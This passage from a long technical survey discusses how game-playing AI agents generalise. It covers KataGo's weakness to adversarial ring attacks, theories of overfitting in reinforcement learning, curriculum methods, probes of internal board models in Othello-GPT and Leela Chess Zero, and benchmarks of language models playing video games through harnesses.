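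The failed repairs show more about KataGo's understanding of living and dead groups than the original losses do. A ring is captured by the same rule as any other group, and an amateur can see the danger by counting the empty points next to it. KataGo's network evaluates groups extremely well in ordinary games, but its evaluations do not follow that rule in every position. After training on some rings, it still failed on others that were larger or had different stones inside, although people find these variants about equally easy to defend against. If the network had learned why the first rings were in danger, it should have recognised the same danger in the others.

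KataGo's search applies the real rules, which is why looking further ahead helps. The program has the information to work out that a ring cannot be saved, but its network often directs the search away from the moves that would show this.

### Human blind spots

Strong human players also have blind spots, but nobody has trained an attacker on millions of games against a grandmaster. Wang and colleagues' attacker played against a program that never changed. A person who could never change their strategy might also lose to an opponent designed to exploit it.

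The usual reply is that people notice the pattern after a few strange losses and change their play. The evidence from Go is indirect, since neither study followed human players as they recovered from such an attack, but it does show that the pattern is easy to learn. Tseng and colleagues say that people can readily explain the defence to novices, and that an amateur can make the right defensive move "virtually 100% of the time".

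This reply compares a person who learns between games with a program that cannot. KataGo could learn during the nine rounds of attack and defence, and each new version soon won over 95% of its games against the attacker it was training against. But it adapted only to the kind of ring it had met, so the next attacker could beat it with a variation. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the program update itself as it plays, which would allow a fairer comparison with people.

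They also propose a standard that doesn't require people to be flawless. An observer who knows how the game ends picks a few moments and hands the decision to a person of ordinary skill, who isn't told what comes next. If the person can consistently turn the loss into a win, the program has a weakness that people don't share. Every version of KataGo in the study failed this test. But the observer picks moments when the program goes wrong, and KataGo would also turn many losses into wins if it took over from a human professional at moments chosen the same way.

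## Why the gap arises and what narrows it

KataGo learned to defend against the rings it had practised on but lost to new ones, much as agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels failed on a third of the levels they had not seen. A sound learning algorithm can produce such failures, because training favours whichever policy scores higher on the training levels, and a policy that relies on details of those levels can outscore one that works everywhere.

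### A door on the left or the right

Suppose each level of a game is a dark room with a door in either the left or the right wall. The level generator picks the side at random with equal odds and gives every level its own background colour. The agent gets a reward of 1 for walking to the wall with the door and 0 for walking to the other wall, and either choice ends the episode. Before walking, it can switch on a lamp and look, which reduces its reward by 0.1. It trains on two levels, a red room with the door on the left and a blue room with the door on the right.

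| Policy | Average return on the two training levels | Average return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise which colour goes with which side | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Look first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An algorithm that maximises the return on the training levels will learn a policy that relies on the colours. In a green room, the colour gives that policy no useful information, so it finds the door half the time.

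Adding levels helps only if it makes memorising harder or less rewarding. If every room has its own colour, an agent can still earn 1.0 by memorising a longer list of colours, and the networks that memorised arbitrary rewards in 1,000 mazes show how long such a list can get. But suppose the generator uses only red and blue, and the agent trains on four rooms of each. A single exception lowers the colour rule's return to 7/8, or 0.875, which is less than the agent earns by looking. The rule earns more than looking only if all rooms of the same colour have their doors on the same side. The chance of that is 1/8 for each colour, or one in 64 for both.

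### What the agent doesn't know

The example simplifies one from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021), in which a robot has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. Peeking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can also follow a hand-drawn map, which it learns to read perfectly in its training zoos but not in every new one. The map shows where the otters are, so strictly speaking their location isn't hidden, just as the colour of a room identifies the door to anyone who has the generator's complete list. But for an agent that has seen only a few maps or colours, the location of the otters or the door is hidden in practice.

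Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a formal problem. A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, is one in which the agent sees only part of the state. They call theirs an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part is whatever the agent has not learned. It starts with a prior P(M), a probability for each game M that might be the real one, where M covers all the levels of the game. The evidence D from the training levels turns this into a posterior P(M | D). Each episode then draws one game from the posterior, and the agent plays it without knowing which it is. If J(π, M) is the return of policy π in game M, the main result is

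expected return at test time = Σ P(M | D) × J(π, M)

where the sum runs over all possible games. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore also the best policy for new levels. The result assumes that the real game was itself drawn from the prior. If the prior rules out the real game, the guarantee is void.

One consequence is that a good policy usually needs memory, even in a game that a perfectly informed player could play without it. Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures of clothing. In each episode, it had up to 20 guesses to name the item in one picture and lost a point for each wrong guess. On new pictures, the network either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until its guesses ran out. Agents that guessed at random after a first mistake, or that tried the remaining labels in order of likelihood, did as well as the network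 in training and better on new pictures.

Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three labels. Repeating the most likely label loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average. Trying the labels from most to least likely loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points. An agent without memory can't do this. Its best option is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which loses about 1.7 points.

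When an agent doesn't know which game it is playing, its best policy may consist of actions that are wrong in every possible game. Suppose button A earns 1 in one game and −2 in another, button B does the reverse, and waiting earns nothing. A player who knew the game would never wait. If both games are equally likely and the agent has no memory, each button earns −0.5 on average, so waiting is best. With memory and a long enough episode, the agent should press A once and switch to B if it loses points.

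Random actions helped on CoinRun, but the theory also implies a limit to what they can do. In a maze with ten forks in a row and a goal at either the far left or the far right, the best policy without memory chooses a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it, so half its attempts succeed. If it also takes a wrong turn a tenth of the time at each of the other nine forks, only 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or 19%, succeed. Randomness helps where the agent is uncertain, but ordinary noise adds the same amount everywhere else too, where it causes mistakes.

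LEEP, the researchers' own method, is meant to add randomness only where it helps. It trains four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels, then gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy chooses each half the time. When the policies agree, the combined policy follows them. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of three Procgen games and matched it on a fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained network, while LEEP avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude substitute for a full posterior.

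### What repetition does to a game

A second theory concerns the effect of replaying the same levels. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) treats a training level as an "instance", a fixed function from sequences of actions to everything that follows. Even chance events are fixed, so if an enemy turned left after a certain series of moves, it will turn left whenever the agent repeats those moves.

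In the game as a whole, the next state depends on the present state and action. In a reused level, the agent can predict more by using the whole history of play, because the history reveals which level it is in:

P(next state | history, action) = Σ P(level i | history) × P(next state | level i, history, action)

If only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, an agent that has passed them can identify the level and predict every hazard ahead. Bertran and colleagues compare such an agent to a speedrunner, who memorises a game to finish it as fast as possible.

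They assume that the training levels are independent draws from the game. Then, for any policy chosen in advance, the average return on those levels is an unbiased estimate of its return on the game as a whole. A trained policy, however, was chosen because it did well on those particular levels. Let J(π, I) be the average return of a policy on the set I of training levels and J(π) its return on the whole game. If π₁ is the best policy for the training levels and π₂ the best for the game, then

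J(π₁, I) ≥ J(π₂, I), but J(π₂) ≥ J(π₁)

These inequalities follow almost directly from the definitions, and the dark room is a case where both are strict. A less obvious result limits the size of the gap:

average size of the gap ≤ √(2C² × MI / N)

Here N is the number of training levels, and returns must lie between −C/2 and C/2. MI is the mutual information between the training levels and the policy, which measures how much one could learn about the levels by examining the policy. With returns between −1 and 1 (C = 2), 800 levels and one unit of mutual information, the average gap is at most √(8/800), or 0.1. With 25 units, it is at most 0.5. If the policy contains no information about which levels it was trained on, the expected gap is zero. Mutual information is hard to measure in a large network, so the bound is more useful for explaining the gap than for predicting it.

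The researchers tested the theory on CoinRun, where the coin was worth 10 points. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. It scored lower than the first agent on the 500 levels, as the inequalities predict. It was also more cautious on them, taking an average of 4.65 frames longer to reach the coin in episodes of roughly 45 to 50 frames, although the difference varied widely between levels.

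Their remedy is to split the 500 levels among ten policies that share most of one network, and to play using the average of the ten. If a blind jump is safe only on one policy's levels, the other nine are unlikely to choose it, so it has little weight in the average. This raised the score on new levels to 8.23, compared with 7.99 for the best standard regularisation method they tried. The remedy worked less well when each policy collected its own experience.

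Both theories concern new levels of the same game. They explain why an agent fails on an unseen CoinRun level, but not why it runs past a coin that someone has moved, since ordinary levels never include a moved coin.

### Difficulty that follows the agent

If the gap comes from training on too few levels, a generator can supply a new level for every episode. However, the agent may never earn a reward to learn from on hard levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* proposed adjusting the difficulty during training. The generator has a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. The setting starts at 0, rises by 0.01 after every win and falls by 0.01 after every loss, so it settles where the agent wins about half its games.

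The researchers compared this with training at the highest difficulty throughout, then tested both kinds of agent on the hardest generated levels and on five human-made ones. The table gives average scores as percentages of the maximum score.

| Game | Generated levels, always hardest | Generated levels, adaptive | Human-made levels, always hardest | Human-made levels, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
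| Frogs | 0 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Zelda | 64 | 66 | 17 | 29 |
| Solarfox | 63 | 41 | 62 | 38 |
| Boulderdash | 28 | 16 | 14 | 4 |

In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents learned only when the difficulty was adaptive. Adaptive difficulty was harmful in Boulderdash, where agents stopped winning at a difficulty of about 0.2 and so never practised on harder levels. Solarfox agents also never reached the hardest levels, though the Solarfox comparison is based on only one training run with the fixed setting and three with the adaptive one.

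Training on newly generated levels stopped the agents from memorising individual layouts, but they could still overfit to patterns in the generator's levels. Agents that won 57% of the hardest generated Frogs levels won none of the five human-made ones. One of those five has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces, but the researchers could not explain the other four failures. Solarfox was the only game in which the agents did about as well on human-made levels as on generated ones.

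### Choosing which levels to practise

A single difficulty setting also requires someone to decide in advance what makes a level hard. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, avoid this by using the agent's own errors. Their method starts from the difference between the reward an agent expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the agent's estimate of its return from state *s*, so δ is much like the error in the Q-learning rule. A level's score is the average size of these errors, combined over later steps, in the agent's most recent attempt. Suppose winning earns 1 and losing earns 0. The agent expects 1 on a level it always wins and 0 on a level it always loses, and is right both times. On a level it wins half the time, it expects 0.5 and is wrong by 0.5 whether it wins or loses. Large errors therefore tend to occur on levels at the edge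 of the agent's ability.

Scores go out of date as the agent improves, so the method also favours levels it has not replayed for a while:

P(replay level i) = (1 − ρ) × P(i by score) + ρ × P(i by time since last played)

The researchers set ρ to 0.1 on Procgen and made the first part depend very steeply on rank. By their formula, the level with the largest errors gets about 90% of the replays until practice brings its errors down.

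With 200 training levels per game, agents that chose which levels to train on earned 28% higher returns on new levels, on average, than agents that trained on levels drawn at random. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. In BigFish, the average return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, while in Heist it went from 2.8 to 2.9, still about what random play earns. Adding a method that alters the training images raised the overall improvement to 76% and the Heist score to 4.9. The choice of levels can also matter more than their number. In one set of grid mazes, agents that chose among 6,000 levels did better on new ones than agents that drew at random from about four billion.

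The method assumes that all levels share the same rules and that the trainer can return to any level. It could also waste practice on levels decided by luck, since the agent's predictions there would stay wrong however much it learned.

### Designing levels for the agent

Prioritised replay can only choose among levels that the generator happens to produce, and a generator that scatters walls at random will almost never build a maze. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train a second program to build the levels. Rewarding it whenever the agent fails does not work, because it learns to wall off the goal. They therefore add a second player, the antagonist, and reward the builder for the regret:

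regret = antagonist's return − agent's return

If a win earns 1, regret is 0 on an impossible level (0 − 0) and on a trivial one (1 − 1). It is 1 only when the antagonist solves the level and the agent doesn't. If quick solutions earn more, the builder does best with the easiest level that the agent still fails, and has to find harder levels as the agent improves.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret if no player can gain by changing its own strategy and the builder and antagonist are jointly playing their best against the agent. If some policy succeeds on every solvable level, and success is worth clearly more than failure, such an agent will also succeed on every solvable level. But nothing guarantees that training reaches this equilibrium.

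The researchers tested the agents on mazes designed by hand. Agents trained on random levels solved neither of the two hardest, called Labyrinth and Maze. Agents trained against a builder rewarded only for making them fail solved 10% of attempts at Labyrinth and none at Maze. The regret-trained agents solved 40% at Labyrinth and 18% at Maze. They had never seen a human-made maze, so some of what they learned transferred, though they still failed most of the time. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, regret training also made the agent more robust to new weights and friction levels than training against an unrestrained opponent did.

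True regret compares the agent with the best possible player, which is not available, so every such method relies on an approximation. *No Regrets* (2024) examines this weakness in methods for discovering curricula. Prioritised replay is now also used in learned simulators. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, each episode uses either a new level generated by a world model or an earlier one chosen by prediction error and time since last use. Because the world model generates the levels, any mistakes in it become part of the curriculum.

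### Many games instead of many levels

Researchers can also vary the game itself. DeepMind's XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), builds each task from a game, a three-dimensional world and sometimes other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extends XLand with richer dynamics, so that different tasks call for experimenting, using tools or dividing up work. *Kinetix* (2024) aims to train general agents on open-ended, physics-based control tasks.

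No fixed set of responses can suit every task in a space like XLand, because the same action may help in one game and do nothing in another. The 2023 agent, called the Adaptive Agent, therefore plays several trials of each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. Training across many tasks in this way is a form of meta-learning, in which slow changes to the network's weights are meant to produce an agent that can learn a new task quickly using only its memory.

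Over five trials in the same dark room, an agent that looks every time averages 0.9. One that looks once and remembers averages (0.9 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 0.98. One that guesses first and remembers the result averages (0.5 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 0.9. Training on many rooms with five trials each would therefore reward finding out and remembering, which is the behaviour the epistemic POMDP requires. Repeated trials also let researchers measure how much the agent improves from one trial to the next, which is a better measure than a single score.

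*Avalon* (2022) took a narrower approach. Its tasks are set in generated 3D worlds, share the same dynamics and differ only in their surroundings. They were still hard for the learning agents of 2022, although *Avalon* describes them as "relatively trivial for people". Varying the surroundings was therefore enough to produce a gap in performance between people and the agents of that time.

### Understanding, or a wider range of practice

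Broader training changes which policies get the most reward. Once memorising colours gets less reward than looking, an agent will look, and can then handle a room of any colour. It has learned something about the game that an agent that memorises colours has not. The benefit extends only to what the training varied, as the moved coin showed.

Success on fresh levels from a broad generator therefore doesn't show whether an agent understands the game, because Chollet's program of stored situations could succeed on them too. Levels from another source are better evidence, but the results there are mixed. Agents had no success in Frogs, lost almost no performance in Solarfox, and succeeded 40% and 18% of the time in the hand-made mazes. These results suggest that broader training mainly extends the range of levels an agent can handle, sometimes well beyond those its generator produces.

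Agents that learn within an episode have a stronger claim to understanding a domain, because they might discover by experiment a rule that no training task contained. But they also learned how to experiment during training. For example, if every training room had a lamp, an agent may have learned to switch on lamps without learning that it needs to find out where the door is. One could test this by breaking the lamp and checking whether the agent looks for the door another way, such as by feeling along the wall.

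## Evidence from inside the network

An agent could pass a behavioural test with a habit it picked up in training, without understanding the game. Two networks can make the same moves in every situation an experimenter tries and still compute those moves in different ways. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers a network produces between its input and its output to find out whether they contain a model of the game.

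### Reading a fact and changing it

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. There are often several hundred in each list. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations and predicts a fact about the game, such as whether a certain square is empty. Researchers train the probe on positions where they know the answer, without changing the network, and then test it on new positions. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

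An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it. Because the moves played so far determine the board, a probe powerful enough to learn the rules could work out the board from a network that merely copied the list of moves. To guard against this, researchers keep the probe small and run the same probe on a network with random weights.

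Intervening on a network's activations gives stronger evidence than a probe alone. If a probe classifies the disc on a square as white, a researcher can alter the activations until the probe classifies it as black, then let the network finish its computation. If the network now predicts the moves that a black disc would make legal, its predictions depend on the activations that were altered.

### The board in Othello-GPT

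In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists alone. Each game was a sequence of up to 60 symbols, each standing for the square where a player placed a disc. The network received no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

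After training on random games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it. That version made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

When linear probes were used to read the board from the network trained on random games, they got at least 20% of the squares wrong, compared with about 27% for a network with random weights. A slightly larger probe with two layers got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network, but still about a quarter wrong on the one with random weights. The board was therefore in the trained network's activations, though apparently in a complicated form.

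Li and colleagues then changed the colour of one square at a time. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the wrong and missing ones. The network made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The results on these boards are especially good evidence because the boards cannot have occurred in training, like Witty and colleagues' unreachable states in Amidar.

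The complicated form resulted from how the researchers had posed the question. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. Because the players alternate, the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for colour cannot account for that change. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, since the researcher may have looked for it in the wrong form.

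The board representation does not explain all of the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares are likely to be legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough to predict them. Changing the board representation in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, so the network seems to use both the board representation and simpler cues.

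The finding extends beyond one network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples.

### Planning in chess and Sokoban

Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves, but a strong player also has to consider how the game could continue. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a neural network with a search like AlphaZero's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, without the search. This network takes in one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It might do this by responding to patterns on the current board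 or by working out future moves internally.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to test whether it looks ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied one square's activations into a run on the original position, and measured the effect.

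Across all the puzzles, replacing the activations for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Even the most influential of the squares with no special role in the puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

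Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. Their results therefore show that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, and the researchers do not claim that it always does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

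The network can also find the right move and then play another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests for look-ahead gave similar but somewhat weaker results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Pushing the activations away from a preference for safe play led the network to solve 71.7% of these puzzles. A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks the knowledge to find the right one, and this caution applies to failures such as KataGo's blind spot.

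Leela's network learned from games played with search, so one might expect it to imitate some of the search's results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that learned from rewards and has no explicit world model of the kind MuZero has. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Earlier work had shown that such agents behave as if they plan. The researchers probed the agent's activations for concepts that would be useful in planning and found plans there, and they could steer what the agent did by altering those plans. Planning requires some way to predict where a push will lead, so the agent probably has at least a partial model of how boxes move.

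### One position reached in two ways

Even an accurate probe can miss faults in a network's model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a network's predictions are consistent with each other. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the same continuations are legal after both, so a network that tracks the position should accept the same continuations in both cases.

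A simplified version of one of their examples shows how the test works. Two players take turns dropping discs into columns A and B. Each column holds three discs, and the game ends when both are full. The sequences "A, B" and "B, A" lead to the same position, with one disc in each column. Suppose a network has learned a poor rule that rejects a column whenever the last two discs went there. The tester proposes two more discs in column A.

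| Moves so far | First extra disc in A | Second extra disc in A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | Accepts | Accepts |
| B, A | Accepts | Rejects |

Both discs are legal in both rows, since column A ends up with exactly three. The network fails the test because it rejects a continuation after "B, A" that it accepts after "A, B". A test of only the next move would have missed the fault, because the network accepts both columns for the next disc after either sequence.

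A second test checks whether the network can tell different positions apart. After "A, A" and after "A, B", both columns are still open, so the legal next moves are the same. But two more discs in column A are legal only after "A, B", because a column holds three discs and "A, A" has already used two of those spaces. A network that always gives both columns the same probability passes the first test perfectly, because it treats every position alike, but it fails the second. Vafa and colleagues calculate that, with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, a network like this would propose a legal move in more than 99% of positions even though it stores nothing about the board.

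They applied both tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. They also let the networks play whole games while replacing some of their moves with random legal ones.

| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Same position, same continuations (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Share of distinguishing continuations recognised | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Fully legal games, no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
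| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 99% | 66% |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 97% | 5% |

The score of 0.00 looks worse than it is because the test is very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of sequences, and a single disagreement gave the pair a score of zero. A network that disagreed with itself on only 5% of continuations would pass all 30 about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). It could also be reasonable for a network that imitates champions to treat the two sequences differently, since the order of moves may reveal something about who is playing.

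Despite both points, the illegal moves after a few replacements still count as a failure. Li and colleagues' probe had misread only about 9% of the squares on the championship network's board, so the network failed even though its board was largely readable. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks recover more structure from random or synthetic games than from real ones. But the random set was also almost 180 times as large, so the difference could come from variety, quantity, or both.

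The same weakness appeared outside games. A network trained on the shortest routes between points in Manhattan nearly always chose a legal next turn. A probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time, but the network scored only 0.10 on the same-position test. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

### What the network learns next

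The network trained on random games passed these tests almost perfectly, but the tests covered only the task it had trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network uses its model of a domain when it learns a new task. A learner can generalize from limited data in many ways, and its inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of them. A network that has learned to represent Othello's board should tend to treat two move sequences alike if they lead to the same board.

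To measure whether the network uses position to generalise, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network further on 100 labelled move sequences. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. In a corridor of five cells, for example, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead from the first cell to the second. If the retrained copies usually give these two sequences the same label, and often give different labels to sequences that end in different cells, the network is using position to generalise.

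A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello predicted a legal move 99.9% of the time. But it was no better than a transformer without Othello training at treating move sequences alike when they lead to the same board, scoring 0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect. It was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. With Othello training, four other types of network improved on the first measure but got worse on the second.

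The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. They gave more similar labels to two different boards when both allowed the same moves. In a related experiment, networks retrained to output the whole board often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Their original training had only required them to get the legal moves right.

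These results conflict less with the earlier probes than they first appear to. A probe that classifies 99.6% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time if its errors were independent. Othello training also helped with new tasks that depend on the board. After further training to identify which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. It had learned a lot about the board, even though it did not consistently use the board to generalise from a few examples.

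A network can therefore contain a partial model and use it to choose moves, yet be unprepared for a change in the rules. If diagonal lines stopped counting in Othello, Othello-GPT would presumably keep flipping discs along diagonals, because its weights produce the board that the old rules imply. Its internal board would be wrong after a few moves. The Othello experiments changed boards, moves and tasks but not the rules, so they don't show how much retraining the network would need. Some agents in ARC-AGI-3 write their model as a program, which could be simpler to repair because changing a rule might mean editing one line.

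### Asking the agent

A language-model agent can answer questions about a game it has just played, so a tester can check some of its knowledge without examining the network's internals. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan et al., 2026) introduces a test of this kind, Task2Quiz. Agents first do tasks in text-based games, such as finding a key and putting it somewhere. They then answer questions about where objects are, how rooms connect, in which direction one room lies from another, which key fits which lock, and whether things are open or locked. The test has 30 environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

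| Model | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but answered fewer questions about the environment correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to what an agent knows about its environment. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the smallest environments and far fewer in the largest, while its quiz score changed comparatively little. Longer tasks require more planning, so an agent can fail them even if it knows its surroundings well.

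The scoring accounts for some of the divergence. An agent gets credit for answering "non-answerable" when it never had the chance to learn the fact in question. Suppose one agent explores everywhere and answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Another sees enough to answer only 40 of them and gets 20 right, the same proportion, but it also correctly calls 40 of the other 60 unanswerable, so it scores 60 despite knowing less. Liu and colleagues report that agents often earned credit this way on questions about directions and connections, so Qwen3-32B's higher total doesn't show that it knew more.

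The differences between types of question are more informative. With a full record of their play, the models correctly answered 63% to 68% of the questions about location, but only 28% to 44% of those about whether things were open or locked. An agent often has to try a door or a box to find out whether it is locked, and Liu and colleagues think agents explore too little beyond what their task requires. Adding separate memory systems to the three open models always lowered their task success and usually lowered their quiz scores, perhaps because the systems' summaries left out details.

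All these questions are about the current state of one environment. An agent could answer them all correctly and still be unable to predict the effect of an action it had never tried.

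## Language models playing well-known games

A language model can often answer questions about a famous game before making a move, because its training data include published rules, maps and strategy guides. The agents in earlier sections learned only from their own play. A language model may explain that a box pushed into a corner can never come out, and then push one there. It may also play well because it has memorized a walkthrough, but such play is weak evidence of how it would do in a game nobody has written about.

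### The model and its harness

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so it cannot press a button itself. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, the program that builds each prompt, processes the reply, calls tools and keeps track of what has happened.

At every turn, the harness captures the screen or reads the positions of objects from the game's memory. It puts the result into a prompt with the goal and the allowed actions. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, such as "right, right, A". The harness finds the action in the reply and presses the buttons. The model's weights don't change while it plays, so it can use what it learned about the game only if a later prompt includes that information.

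A game with thousands of turns does not fit into one prompt, so the harness must drop old turns, summarise them or let the model keep notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Notes can preserve mistakes. The blogger qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5* mentions a small model that wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and relied on the note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

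Each addition to a harness does part of the playing for the model. If the harness supplies exact coordinates, the model no longer needs to find the walls in a picture. If the harness includes a route finder, the model only picks a destination. A second model that checks the notes does some of the remembering and judging. With only screenshots and notes, the model does nearly everything itself. When qingze examined nine open-source harnesses for Pokémon, only one gave the model nothing but screenshots, and another never passed the screenshot to the model.

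### Six games with and without help

Models scored very low on early tests that gave them little help. VideoGameBench (2025) tests whether models that read images can complete popular games. According to qingze, the best models completed 0.48% of them when given raw screenshots of games running in real time. BALROG, a 2024 collection of games, also tests planning by language models.

A test cannot separate good models from bad ones when most scores are close to zero or to random play. In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) therefore built a harness with parts that experimenters can switch on and off. They tested 13 models on Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Sokoban, Candy Crush, the number puzzle 2048 and Ace Attorney, a courtroom game about finding contradictions in testimony. The harness's perception part turns the screen into text such as "Box at (2,3)". Its memory part stores recent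 moves and adds written lessons about what went wrong.

The table gives average scores from the preprint *lmgame-Bench* (2025) for some of the models, all from 2024 or early 2025. The figures for o3 come mostly from single runs.

| Model | Sokoban, off | Sokoban, on | Tetris, off | Tetris, on | Candy Crush, off | Candy Crush, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 42.0 | 106.0 | 647.0 |
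| o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 15.0 | 25.3 | 110.7 | 487.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 23.3 | 177.3 | 416.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 126.3 | 484.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 59.0 | 147.3 |
| Random play | 0.0 | – | 10.2 | – | 116.5 | – |

Without the harness, eight of the ten models that could read images did worse than random play in Candy Crush. Across all the games, 60% of runs without the harness beat random play, compared with 86.7% of runs with it.

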